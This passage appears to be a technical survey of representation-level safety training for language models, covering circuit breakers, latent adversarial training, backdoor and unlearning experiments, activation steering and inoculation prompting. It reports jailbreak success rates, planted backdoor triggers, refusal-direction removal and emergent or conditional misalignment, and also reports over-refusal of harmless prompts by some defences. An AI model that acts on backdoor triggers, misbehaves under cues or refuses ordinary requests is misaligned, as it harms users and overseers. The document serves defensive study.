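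The retain set seems to explain much of the problem. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the published RR version of Llama-3 on two sets of harmless prompts. It answered 85.8% of the XSTest prompts, about the same as the original model, but XSTest had been part of its retain set. On WildJailbreak, it answered only 52.4%, while the original answered 92.0%.

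Yousefpour and colleagues then trained their own circuit-breaking version on data partly from WildJailbreak. It answered 89.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, and its average attack success rate was 8.6%, close to the published version's 8.0%. The rerouting loss therefore doesn't have to cause a high refusal rate. But the improvement appeared on prompts similar to the new training data, so it may not extend to other subjects.

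### Successors with a more specific target

Most of the later methods give harmful activations somewhere to go. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out two things that the RR loss leaves out. It doesn't separate the new harmful activations from the new harmless ones, and it doesn't bring the harmful ones together. Their replacement for the rerouting loss is

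ReLU(d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m)

where d is a distance, p is the average of the new harmful activations and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when h′ is closer to p than to its old position h by at least m. For example, with a margin of 1, distances of 2 to p and 5 to h give a loss of 0, while distances of 4 and 4 give a loss of 1. A second term of the same form keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from p.

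Simko and colleagues also trained small attack modules inside the model to generate harder examples. They tested embedding attacks on 41 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if any of six configurations worked. On Llama-3-8B, the attacks succeeded on 29.3% of requests with circuit breakers, 12.2% with the new loss, and 4.9% with the new loss and the attack modules.

Yousefpour and colleagues' method, RepBend, pushes harmful activations as far as possible from their original positions while making them resemble one another. In their tests, it reduced the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B to 3.1%, and the model still answered 89.2% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Because the distance has no upper limit, the loss can keep falling without end, and Simko and colleagues note that training needs a careful stopping rule. They found that the published RepBend model solved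 49% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 75% for the original Llama-3.

*X-Boundary* (2025) separates harmful activations from those of safe prompts near the boundary between the two. It targets attacks that spread a request over several messages, while Zou and colleagues had considered only single exchanges. On Llama-3-8B, one such attack succeeded as often against X-Boundary as against circuit breakers, but the model trained with X-Boundary refused harmless prompts 20.05% less often on average.

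*HARC* (July 2026), the most recent of these methods, builds on earlier findings that a model represents "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" as two different directions in the residual stream. Chua, Wu and colleagues found that some jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction and others by suppressing the harmfulness direction. The harmfulness signal often returned once the model was writing its answer, in line with *Any-Depth Alignment*.

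HARC trains the model to activate both directions together. For a harmful prompt, its loss is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the activations and the two directions. With a margin m of 0.5, a prompt that scores 0.6 on harmfulness but 0.1 on refusal has a loss of 0.4, and all of it comes from the missing refusal signal. A similar loss applies to the average activations over the first 32 tokens of the response. Because training gradually moves the directions, the program measures them again every 200 steps. It also selects the layers by a formula, which removes one of the choices that a developer would otherwise have to make for each new model.

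Chua and colleagues compared the methods on newer models. The ASR below is an average over four attacks, and the refusal rate is for harmless prompts from XSTest.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR | Llama-3.1-8B, refusals | Qwen-2.5-7B, ASR | Qwen-2.5-7B, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
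| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Circuit breakers still helped Llama a good deal but did little for Qwen. RepBend's low ASR is almost meaningless here, because the model refused nearly everything. RepBend did far better in its developers' tests, so its settings probably don't transfer well between models. The same may be true of circuit breakers on Qwen. HARC had the best balance, but its developers ran the comparison and didn't test attacks designed to defeat it. HARC also did little against CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task. On Llama, that attack's ASR fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%, because the disguised requests hardly activated either direction and the loss had no signal to strengthen.

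### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives an attack more text to influence. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon et al., 2025) applied circuit breakers to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Harmful responses to one set of direct requests fell from 37.3% to 1.7%, but the average attack success rate over five attacks rose from 52.6% to 62.1%. Translated requests and prefilled reasoning succeeded much more often after the training than before.

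Jeung and colleagues attribute the failure to the demands of multi-step reasoning. However, they used the settings from the 2024 experiments, so circuit breaking might do better if tuned for this model. Their alternative relies almost entirely on data. It trains the model to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first" and does not constrain the rest. Training on 40 harmful prompts and 40 mathematics problems lowered the average attack success rate to 8.8%.

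Two methods from 2026 again target the model's activations. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) temporarily prunes the parts of a model most active in abilities such as reasoning, which reveals safety features that those parts had masked. It then trains the full model's activations towards those features. The target comes from the model itself, whereas RR depends on a prepared set of harmful answers. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) adds a small output layer that predicts a safety classifier's verdict before the reasoning starts. The gradient from that prediction trains the model to represent the risk in its activations early. The method lowered the ASR of several attacks without weakening the model's reasoning.

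Some recent work on agents reads the model's activations without changing its weights. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) studies indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. The defence compares activations from normal and hijacked runs and stops the agent before it carries out a harmful action. Detection worked much better when the agent was filling in a tool's input than when it was calling the function. Whoever runs the agent must have access to the model's activations.

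## How does latent adversarial training work?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches during training for changes to a model's activations that would make it misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite them. Circuit breaking instead uses a fixed rule for where harmful activations should not point. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) applied LAT, which came from image models, to language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Later that year, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues) aimed the search at a specific bad behaviour.

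### Two nested optimisations

Suppose f is the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations in the residual stream, and g is the part that turns those activations into probabilities for the response. The adversary, which is a search algorithm, adds a perturbation δ to the activations. The length of δ can't exceed a radius ε. In the untargeted form, training solves

min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

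where θ is the weights, y is the desired response and L is the loss. The inner step finds the δ that makes y least likely, and the outer step updates the weights to make y likely anyway. Sharpness-aware minimisation has the same structure but perturbs the weights.

The targeted form also uses an undesirable response ỹ:

δ* = argmin over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

min over θ of Σ L(g(f(x) + δ*), y)

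To train refusals, Sheshadri and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The adversary minimises

−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

and the model minimises the same expression with c and r swapped. Both calculations include the perturbation.

The adversary searches by projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Compute the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to δ, keeping the weights fixed.
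2. Move δ a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. With ε = 3, for example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (1.8, 2.4).
4. Repeat several times, then keep δ fixed and update the weights.

A recipe in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 PGD steps, a radius of 6 and four weight updates per round. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that even eight PGD steps take about two-thirds of the training computation.

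Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the activations at the prompt's token positions. The adversary's loss uses the harmful answer and the model's loss uses the refusal, so a perturbation fitted to the fifth token of the harmful answer would make no sense at the fifth token of the refusal. Both losses use the same prompt, and attention carries the effect of its perturbed activations into the response.

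They also found that attacking several layers at once usually worked better than attacking one. After trying different choices, they settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own radius.

A model could satisfy the defence loss by refusing everything, so training also needs a loss term on harmless text, computed without the perturbation. This term can be ordinary SFT on helpful responses or a KL penalty that keeps the new model's token probabilities on this text close to those of the frozen original. Sheshadri and colleagues used SFT for Llama-2 and the KL penalty for Llama-3, and generally got better results with the penalty. They suggest that it helps when the model writes better responses than those in the harmless dataset, because SFT would teach it to imitate the weaker ones.

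### Choosing the radius

Suppose a model refuses whenever the score w·h is positive, where h is the activation vector and w has length 1. A harmful prompt scores 2. The most damaging perturbation points directly against w and lowers the score by its full length. With a radius (maximum perturbation length) of 0.5, the score falls to 1.5 and the model still refuses. With a radius of 3, it falls to −1 and the model complies. If the loss is log(1 + exp(−score)), it rises from 0.13 to 0.20 in the first case and to 1.31 in the second, so the small radius provides little training signal.

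Making the model more confident doesn't help. Doubling w doubles the score to 4, but it also doubles the damage from a perturbation of length 3 to 6. One remedy that does work is to change the earlier layers so that the harmful prompt scores 4, which leaves 1 after the attack. Another is to raise b, which makes the model refuse more readily:

| Prompt | Score with b = 0 | Score with b = 1.5 | Result with b = 1.5 |
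|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, attacked at radius 3 | −1 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| Harmless but suspicious, no attack | −1 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| Clearly harmless, no attack | −2 | −0.5 | Answers |

Raising b is an easy solution, but the model now also refuses a suspicious-looking harmless prompt that it used to answer.

With a radius of 5, raising b can't work because the adversary can lower the harmful prompt's score to −3, below that of the clearly harmless prompt. Any b that makes the model refuse the harmful prompt also makes it refuse the harmless one. Training would have to push the two kinds of prompt further apart in the earlier layers. The model also uses those layers for everything else, so too large a radius damages capability.

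Real models are not linear, and Casper and colleagues say it is hard to choose the radius in a principled way. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several values in every experiment. When they combined LAT with the unlearning method RMU, using too large a radius at an early layer prevented the model from unlearning.

### Backdoors with unknown triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd keyword. Someone can plant one by tampering with the training data. If the defender knows the trigger, as *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes, they can write prompts that contain it and check what the model does. Otherwise, they can't feasibly find it by trying every possible string. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there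 are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe.

The case for working on activations is strongest when the trigger is unknown, because nobody can write examples that contain it. A trigger works by changing the model's activations. If the change at the attacked layer is smaller than the perturbation radius, the adversary can find it without knowing the trigger. This isn't a guarantee, because PGD may miss that perturbation and a trigger also adds tokens of its own.

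The first results on a language model were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, each of which made the model produce a nonsensical string after a keyword. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 clean examples, either with untargeted LAT or with perturbations to the input embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer). LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding perturbations did with one dataset and worse with another. Some settings of both methods made the backdoors stronger.

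Targeted LAT did much better. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models from a backdoor-finding competition, each of which gave harmful answers after a secret keyword. They trained each one with DPO, with and without LAT, on the same pairs of harmless and harmful responses. They also tried adding approximate triggers that a competition team had reconstructed. A separate model scored the safety of the responses to prompts containing the real trigger, with higher scores being safer. The results for four of the models were:

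| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, approximate triggers | DPO with LAT, approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23\\/**9821; | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor. With approximate triggers, it scored −12.7 without LAT and 2.4 with it.

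The text was the same with and without LAT, so the perturbations must account for the improvement. But some of the backdoor's effect remained, as the ILoveAppleJuice model scored 3.9 without its trigger and only 0.0 with it. LAT usually lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone, though in one run with approximate triggers the score fell from 46.4% to 44.1%.

The adversary also had a hint, because its target was harmful text, which is what the backdoors produced. A defender who didn't suspect the right kind of behaviour would have no such target. Untargeted LAT doesn't need one, but its results were mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors that survived safety training in earlier research, but their own tests covered only the five competition models.

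More recent work may weaken the case for access to activations. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) finds that backdoors for the same task can change activations in very similar ways even when their triggers differ. Its method plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave well when that trigger appears, which also suppresses the unknown backdoor. Both steps can be carried out with datasets alone. The defender still has to guess what kind of behaviour the unknown backdoor produces, as with targeted LAT. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) plants eight backdoors, such as switching to French or writing in capitals, and removes one at a time to examine how far such effects spread.

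### Unlearning

For unlearning, the adversary looks for perturbations that bring the unwanted knowledge back. Sheshadri and colleagues first tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat forget Harry Potter. Their baseline trained the model towards a version of the books with generic names and away from the original text. They used GPT-4 to score how much the model's responses revealed about the series. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the original model scored 0.575, the baseline 0.116 and the baseline with LAT 0.039. LAT also reduced the score for questions in Spanish from 0.038 to 0.012, but the MMLU score fell from 45.6% to 43.9%.

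The second experiment used Zephyr-7B and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The team added LAT to RMU and to gradient ascent, which raises the loss on unwanted text. After unlearning, they trained each model repeatedly on the same two examples of the removed material, for up to 20 steps. The table shows accuracy after this relearning attack. Chance accuracy is 25%.

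| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| RMU | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0% | 31.0% |

On average, relearning from two examples recovered 74.7% of the lost accuracy without LAT and 59.9% with it. LAT therefore made the unlearning more durable but did not prevent relearning.

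Che and colleagues later found the opposite on Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on the biology questions was 26% after RMU and 32% after RMU with LAT. After the strongest tampering attack, these rose to 57% and 64%. Too large a radius could explain this, but inexperience with the method probably doesn't, because Casper worked on both studies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) added LAT to circuit breaking in 6.9-billion-parameter models. The combination did about as well overall as circuit breaking alone, though it tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better.

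### Side effects and later work

Sheshadri and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B still answered 99.8% of harmless requests after LAT. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) used a harder test of this, 130 prompts from OR-Bench, in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*. The original Llama-3-8B refused 10.0% of the prompts, compared with 37.2% after untargeted LAT and 44.6% after targeted LAT. MMLU scores changed by less than half a percentage point, so a developer who tested only knowledge would have missed the increase in refusals.

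Yi and colleagues also looked at the activations of models trained with their own version of LAT, which subtracts refusal features instead of searching with PGD. Before training, suspicious-looking harmless prompts had activations similar to those of other harmless prompts. After training, their activations lay between those of other harmless prompts and those of harmful ones. The team reduced the refusals by correcting these activations when the model runs. On Mistral-7B, this lowered the refusal rate from 83.1% to 45.0% but raised the ASR of one strong attack from 10.7% to 26.4%.

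LAT can also make refusals easier to switch off for someone with access to the weights. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied Llama-2-7B-Chat after untargeted LAT. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the differences between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts, compared with about 54% in the original model. When the team removed the direction most associated with refusal from each model's activations, the LAT model refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original 20.4%, and a model trained with perturbed embeddings 38.1%. The difference between the LAT model and the original is within the margin of error, but LAT clearly did worse than the simpler method of perturbing embeddings.

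Sheshadri et al. found that the dataset, layers and radius all affected the results, and that training became unstable when they combined LAT with R2D2, which generates text attacks during training. For classifiers, He et al. cut LAT's computation per step by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. They ran the adversary's search on a smaller, pruned copy of the model and trained only a small correction to the activations.

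*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) partly explains why training on perturbed embeddings that match no real text can protect against attacks written in text. Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the error under attack for a simplified transformer that learns linear regression, and this limit falls as the perturbation radius used in training grows. Based on this theory, they also added a penalty on uneven scaling in the embedding matrix, which improved the balance between robustness and usefulness in tests on six language models. The proof doesn't cover ordinary language models or perturbations in deeper layers.

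Applying LAT to a different kind of data may broaden its effect. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) replaces harmful requests with statements from a personality questionnaire, and the adversary pushes the model to agree with the undesirable ones.

Ordinary text can still be the better choice. *SecPO* (2026) tested six versions of embedding attacks while training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO to resist prompt injection. The attack success rate was 2.2% to 7.0% with these versions and 1.8% with DPO on a fixed set of text examples. The paper used text attacks in its remaining experiments, partly because the attackers the defence targets can supply only text.

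## What does steering activations during training change?

Latent adversarial training searches for a new harmful perturbation at every step. Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), adds one fixed perturbation chosen in advance. It also serves a different purpose, letting a developer train on flawed data without the model picking up the flaw. For example, a set of financial answers might teach a model about finance but also teach it to give reckless advice.

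### Finding a trait direction

The method needs a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to a trait, such as malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (stating made-up facts). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, followed Chen's recipe to find one for malice:

1. Ask the model the same questions twice, once with the instruction "You are an evil assistant" and once with "You are a helpful assistant".
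2. Have a second model score each answer for malice from 0 to 100. Keep a pair of answers only if the first scores at least 50 and the second scores less.
3. At each layer, average the activations over the tokens of the malicious answers, and do the same for the helpful ones.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

v = h̄(trait) − h̄(neutral)

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v is (2, 0). Both sets answer the same questions, so the subtraction removes most of what reflects the subject matter.

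In inference-time steering, adding v while the model writes an answer brings out the trait, and subtracting v suppresses it. Developers can also write such steering into the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that this edit persisted through later fine-tuning, even in runs where the behaviour reverted.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted these directions from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and found usable ones within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early directions still steered the finished chat model, but the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. A direction for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. A developer therefore does better to extract the direction from its own finished model, which took less than one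 GPU-hour in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025).

### Why adding a trait can prevent it

During fine-tuning, preventative steering replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. After training, the developer removes αv.

In a simplified case, the trait is a single number, the position along v, and fitting the training data requires a shift of 2. Steering supplies s and the weights supply w, so the loss is ½(s + w − 2)². The gradient with respect to w is s + w − 2, so training stops when w = 2 − s. Removing the steering leaves only the weights' shift of 2 − s.

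| Steering during training (s) | Gradient at the start (w = 0) | Shift left after removing the steering |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | 4 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |

If steering supplies the full 2, the gradient along the trait direction is zero and the weights learn nothing there. If it supplies only 1.5, the weights learn the remaining 0.5. The model can still learn the rest of the data because the gradients in other directions aren't zero.

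In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a model away from a misaligned persona during full fine-tuning, a real counterpart to the first row of the table. Broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it.

Effective preventative steering resembles the last row more than the fourth. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers and measured which way the loss would push the activations at the start of training. Without steering, it pushed them slightly towards the malice direction (average cosine 0.0122). Steering at a strength of 2 reversed the push (−0.0214). The push was close to zero at a strength of about 0.75, but stronger steering kept lowering the fine-tuned model's malice score, which was 91.7 without steering, 63.3 at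 a strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9.

Overshooting also lets steering reduce a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model they had already made malicious and continued training it on the same data. Its maliciousness score ended 61 points lower with steering than without.

The one-dimensional example leaves out other ways a network can learn a trait. When Grant and colleagues deleted the gradient along the malice direction at every layer, without steering, the model became almost as malicious as it did with the full gradient (89.6 against 90.0). When they forced that part of the gradient to point away from malice, the score fell to 0.5. Forcing it towards malice while training on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7. The sign of the gradient along this direction therefore affects what the model learns, but setting it to zero is not enough to stop the model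 from learning malice.

### How well steering works

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025), by the method's inventors, tested it on an ordinary task by teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each phrased as 20 questions and answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model more likely to hallucinate, or invent facts. Preventative steering strong enough to return hallucination to its original level left accuracy at 79%, while inference-time steering with the same effect on hallucination reduced it to 37%. Preventative steering also preserved the model's MMLU score.

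A harder test is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on flawed code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. Steering with a malice direction during training reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 96.6% on average, but it often blocked the narrow behaviour too. On held-out legal questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 22.7% to 3.9%, so steering might also hinder a model from learning a customer's legitimate but unusual task. It did not impair learning on two harmless tasks, arithmetic with redefined symbols and questions in Faroese.

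Steering failed in a small reinforcement learning (RL) test on grade-school mathematics, though. Without steering, RL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the malice direction added at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66.0%, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38.3%. This is probably because steering degrades the responses the model trains on, as well as changing the gradient. Anyone using steering in a modern training run would have to solve this problem or confine the method to supervised stages.

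Steering can also change other behaviour unintentionally. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on data that encourage hallucination or sycophancy and raised the steering strength from 0 to 3. With the hallucination data, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 61.0% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, yet the hallucination score stayed at 70% or above. Much of this drop in attack success may come from restoring refusals that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened.

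Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, and Qwen2.5-14B complied with 59% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, up from 42%. As with LAT, MMLU scores hardly moved and did not reflect these changes. Tang and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so the large shifts are more reliable than the small ones.

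The weak effect that Tang and colleagues found on hallucination seems to conflict with Chen and Arditi's result, but the experiments differed. Chen and Arditi steered every layer and trained on true facts, while Tang and colleagues steered one layer and trained on data that strongly encouraged the model to make things up. Grant and colleagues also steered one layer, and this barely reduced hallucination, from 99.3 to 86.0.

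### Removing a direction instead of adding it

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from a model's activations during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The developer first fine-tunes the model normally, then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which its activations changed most. A person or another model reads the text that activates each direction most strongly and picks out the directions that represent the unwanted concept.

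The developer then fine-tunes the original model again, this time replacing the activations at the chosen layers with

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. For example, if the only direction is (1, 0), this turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), while steering by (2, 0) would turn it into (5, 4). The projection also removes the gradient along these directions. The developer switches it off after training.

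Steering adds the activation shift that helps fit the training data, so there is less pressure on the weights to produce it. CAFT prevents the weights from producing that shift in the chosen directions, which pushes the model to fit the data in some other way, ideally by learning the narrow task without the broader trait.

Drake and Eberstadt tested this kind of projection on a single persona direction. In a LoRA run, it cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6% while the model kept the narrow coding skill. Projecting out a random direction left misalignment at 4.4%. In full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, the projection cut the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, deleting only the gradient did almost nothing, perhaps because later layers could still use the trait from the unchanged activations. This explanation is uncertain because the two experiments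 used different data.

Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with steering in nine setups, using models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each dataset combined a trait to learn with a trait to avoid. One contained dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and the model had to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. On average, steering offered a better balance than CAFT between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one, but the confidence intervals were wide. The team took CAFT's directions from a separate model trained only on the unwanted trait, so the result may not hold for the original version of CAFT.

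### Can a prompt do the same job?

Inoculation prompting is a data-only method. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to each training example and leaves it out after training. The instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training does less to make such answers the model's default. Two 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the method at about the same time, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues. Wichers and colleagues point out that it is easier to adopt than steering because it requires only a change of prompt. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 study at Anthropic in which it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production RL.

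Grant and colleagues compared steering with inoculation prompting. To make the comparison fair, they wrote the malicious answers in capital letters and set each method's strength so that the model still picked up roughly half of the capitalisation. On the same test questions, the malice score was 91.9 without a defence, 37.5 with steering and 31.5 with inoculation, so a prompt can limit a new trait about as well as a vector can.

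Inoculation and steering still work differently. Inoculation lowered the loss on the malicious data from 3.70 to 3.36, while steering raised it to 3.97. Inoculation brought the push towards malice close to zero (a cosine of 0.0023) but didn't reverse it. It was also much worse at removing an existing trait. On the already malicious model, inoculation with three prompts lowered the final score by 0.7 points, compared with 61 for steering. Using one fixed prompt helped somewhat. On a mildly malicious model, it lowered the score by 4.8 points, while steering lowered it by 28.2.

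Neither inoculation nor steering is stronger in general. On Llama-3.1-8B, the malice score was 0.9 with inoculation and 55.8 with steering. But Kaczér and colleagues found that steering worked better against emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the share of general questions that the model gave a misaligned answer to.

| Fine-tuning data | No defence | Steering | Inoculation prompting | Selected safe data |
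|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 16.5% | 0.8% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 17.9% | 1.3% |

Inoculation worked better on the 32-billion-parameter version of the model. The last column is a second data-only method, in which the developer adds 5% of safe examples to the training set. To choose them, Kaczér and colleagues scored each example in a general dataset by

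(L_misaligned − L_aligned) / L_aligned

where L is the loss that a model assigns to the answer. (The real formula adds a small constant to the denominator.) An answer with a loss of 3 under deliberately misaligned models and 2 under the aligned one scores 0.5. The team took the highest-scoring examples and dropped refusals, which had made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. The selected data reduced misalignment by 94.3% on average, almost as much as steering, and still let the model learn the narrow task. Kaczér and colleagues rated this the best method overall.

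Steering activations has a clearer advantage when the model can't or won't show the trait on request. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases: a cipher that the model didn't know, hate speech that it refused to write, and sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods in these tests, while steering succeeded with the cipher and the hate speech. The steering vectors still came from contrasting prompts. The usual filter rejected every pair of answers, so the team used the pairs with the largest difference in score. Even a weak response to a prompt can therefore give a usable steering vector.

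Riché and colleagues also introduced the inoculation adapter, which doesn't depend on prompts. It is a LoRA trained only on the unwanted trait. The developer attaches it, frozen, while a second LoRA learns the task, and then removes the first. The adapters suppressed the unwanted trait in all three cases, although the basic version kept less of the wanted trait than steering did.

### Misbehaviour that returns with the right cue

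A model can pass standard tests after inoculation and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed this for inoculation prompting and two other data-only remedies: mixing in harmless data and training on harmless data afterwards.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, the training data was 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Almost all answers were acceptable under normal conditions, but when told to format the answer as a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1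 did so 31.2% of the time. In models first trained on insecure code alone, coding cues still triggered misalignment after further training on 10,000 harmless examples.

After inoculation, the inoculation prompt brought the misbehaviour back, and so did harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model trained on its own responses or when the training data included written reasoning, conditions that are closer to those of production RL. Kaczér and colleagues' selected examples are also a way of mixing in safe data, so they need the same test.

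A prompt's wording does not reliably show whether it will trigger behaviour learned in training. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. The team then measured how closely the activations under various other prompts matched those from training. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misbehaviour was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity of the text. For a model trained to answer in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text. A developer who inoculates with text alone may therefore still need access to activations to predict which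 prompts will trigger the trained behaviour.

Inoculation midtraining is meant to avoid accidental triggers by using an invented cue with no other meaning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron base model. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may behave unsafely where this token appears, but not elsewhere. They then gave it ordinary chat training and finally fine-tuned it on risky financial, medical and sports advice with the token in the system prompt.

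Without the token, the model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had seen the same prompts but not the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rate fell from 0.41 to 0.17. However, ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further and did about as well on emergent misalignment. Prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning still raised the rate of misbehaviour without the token. The benefits also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters.

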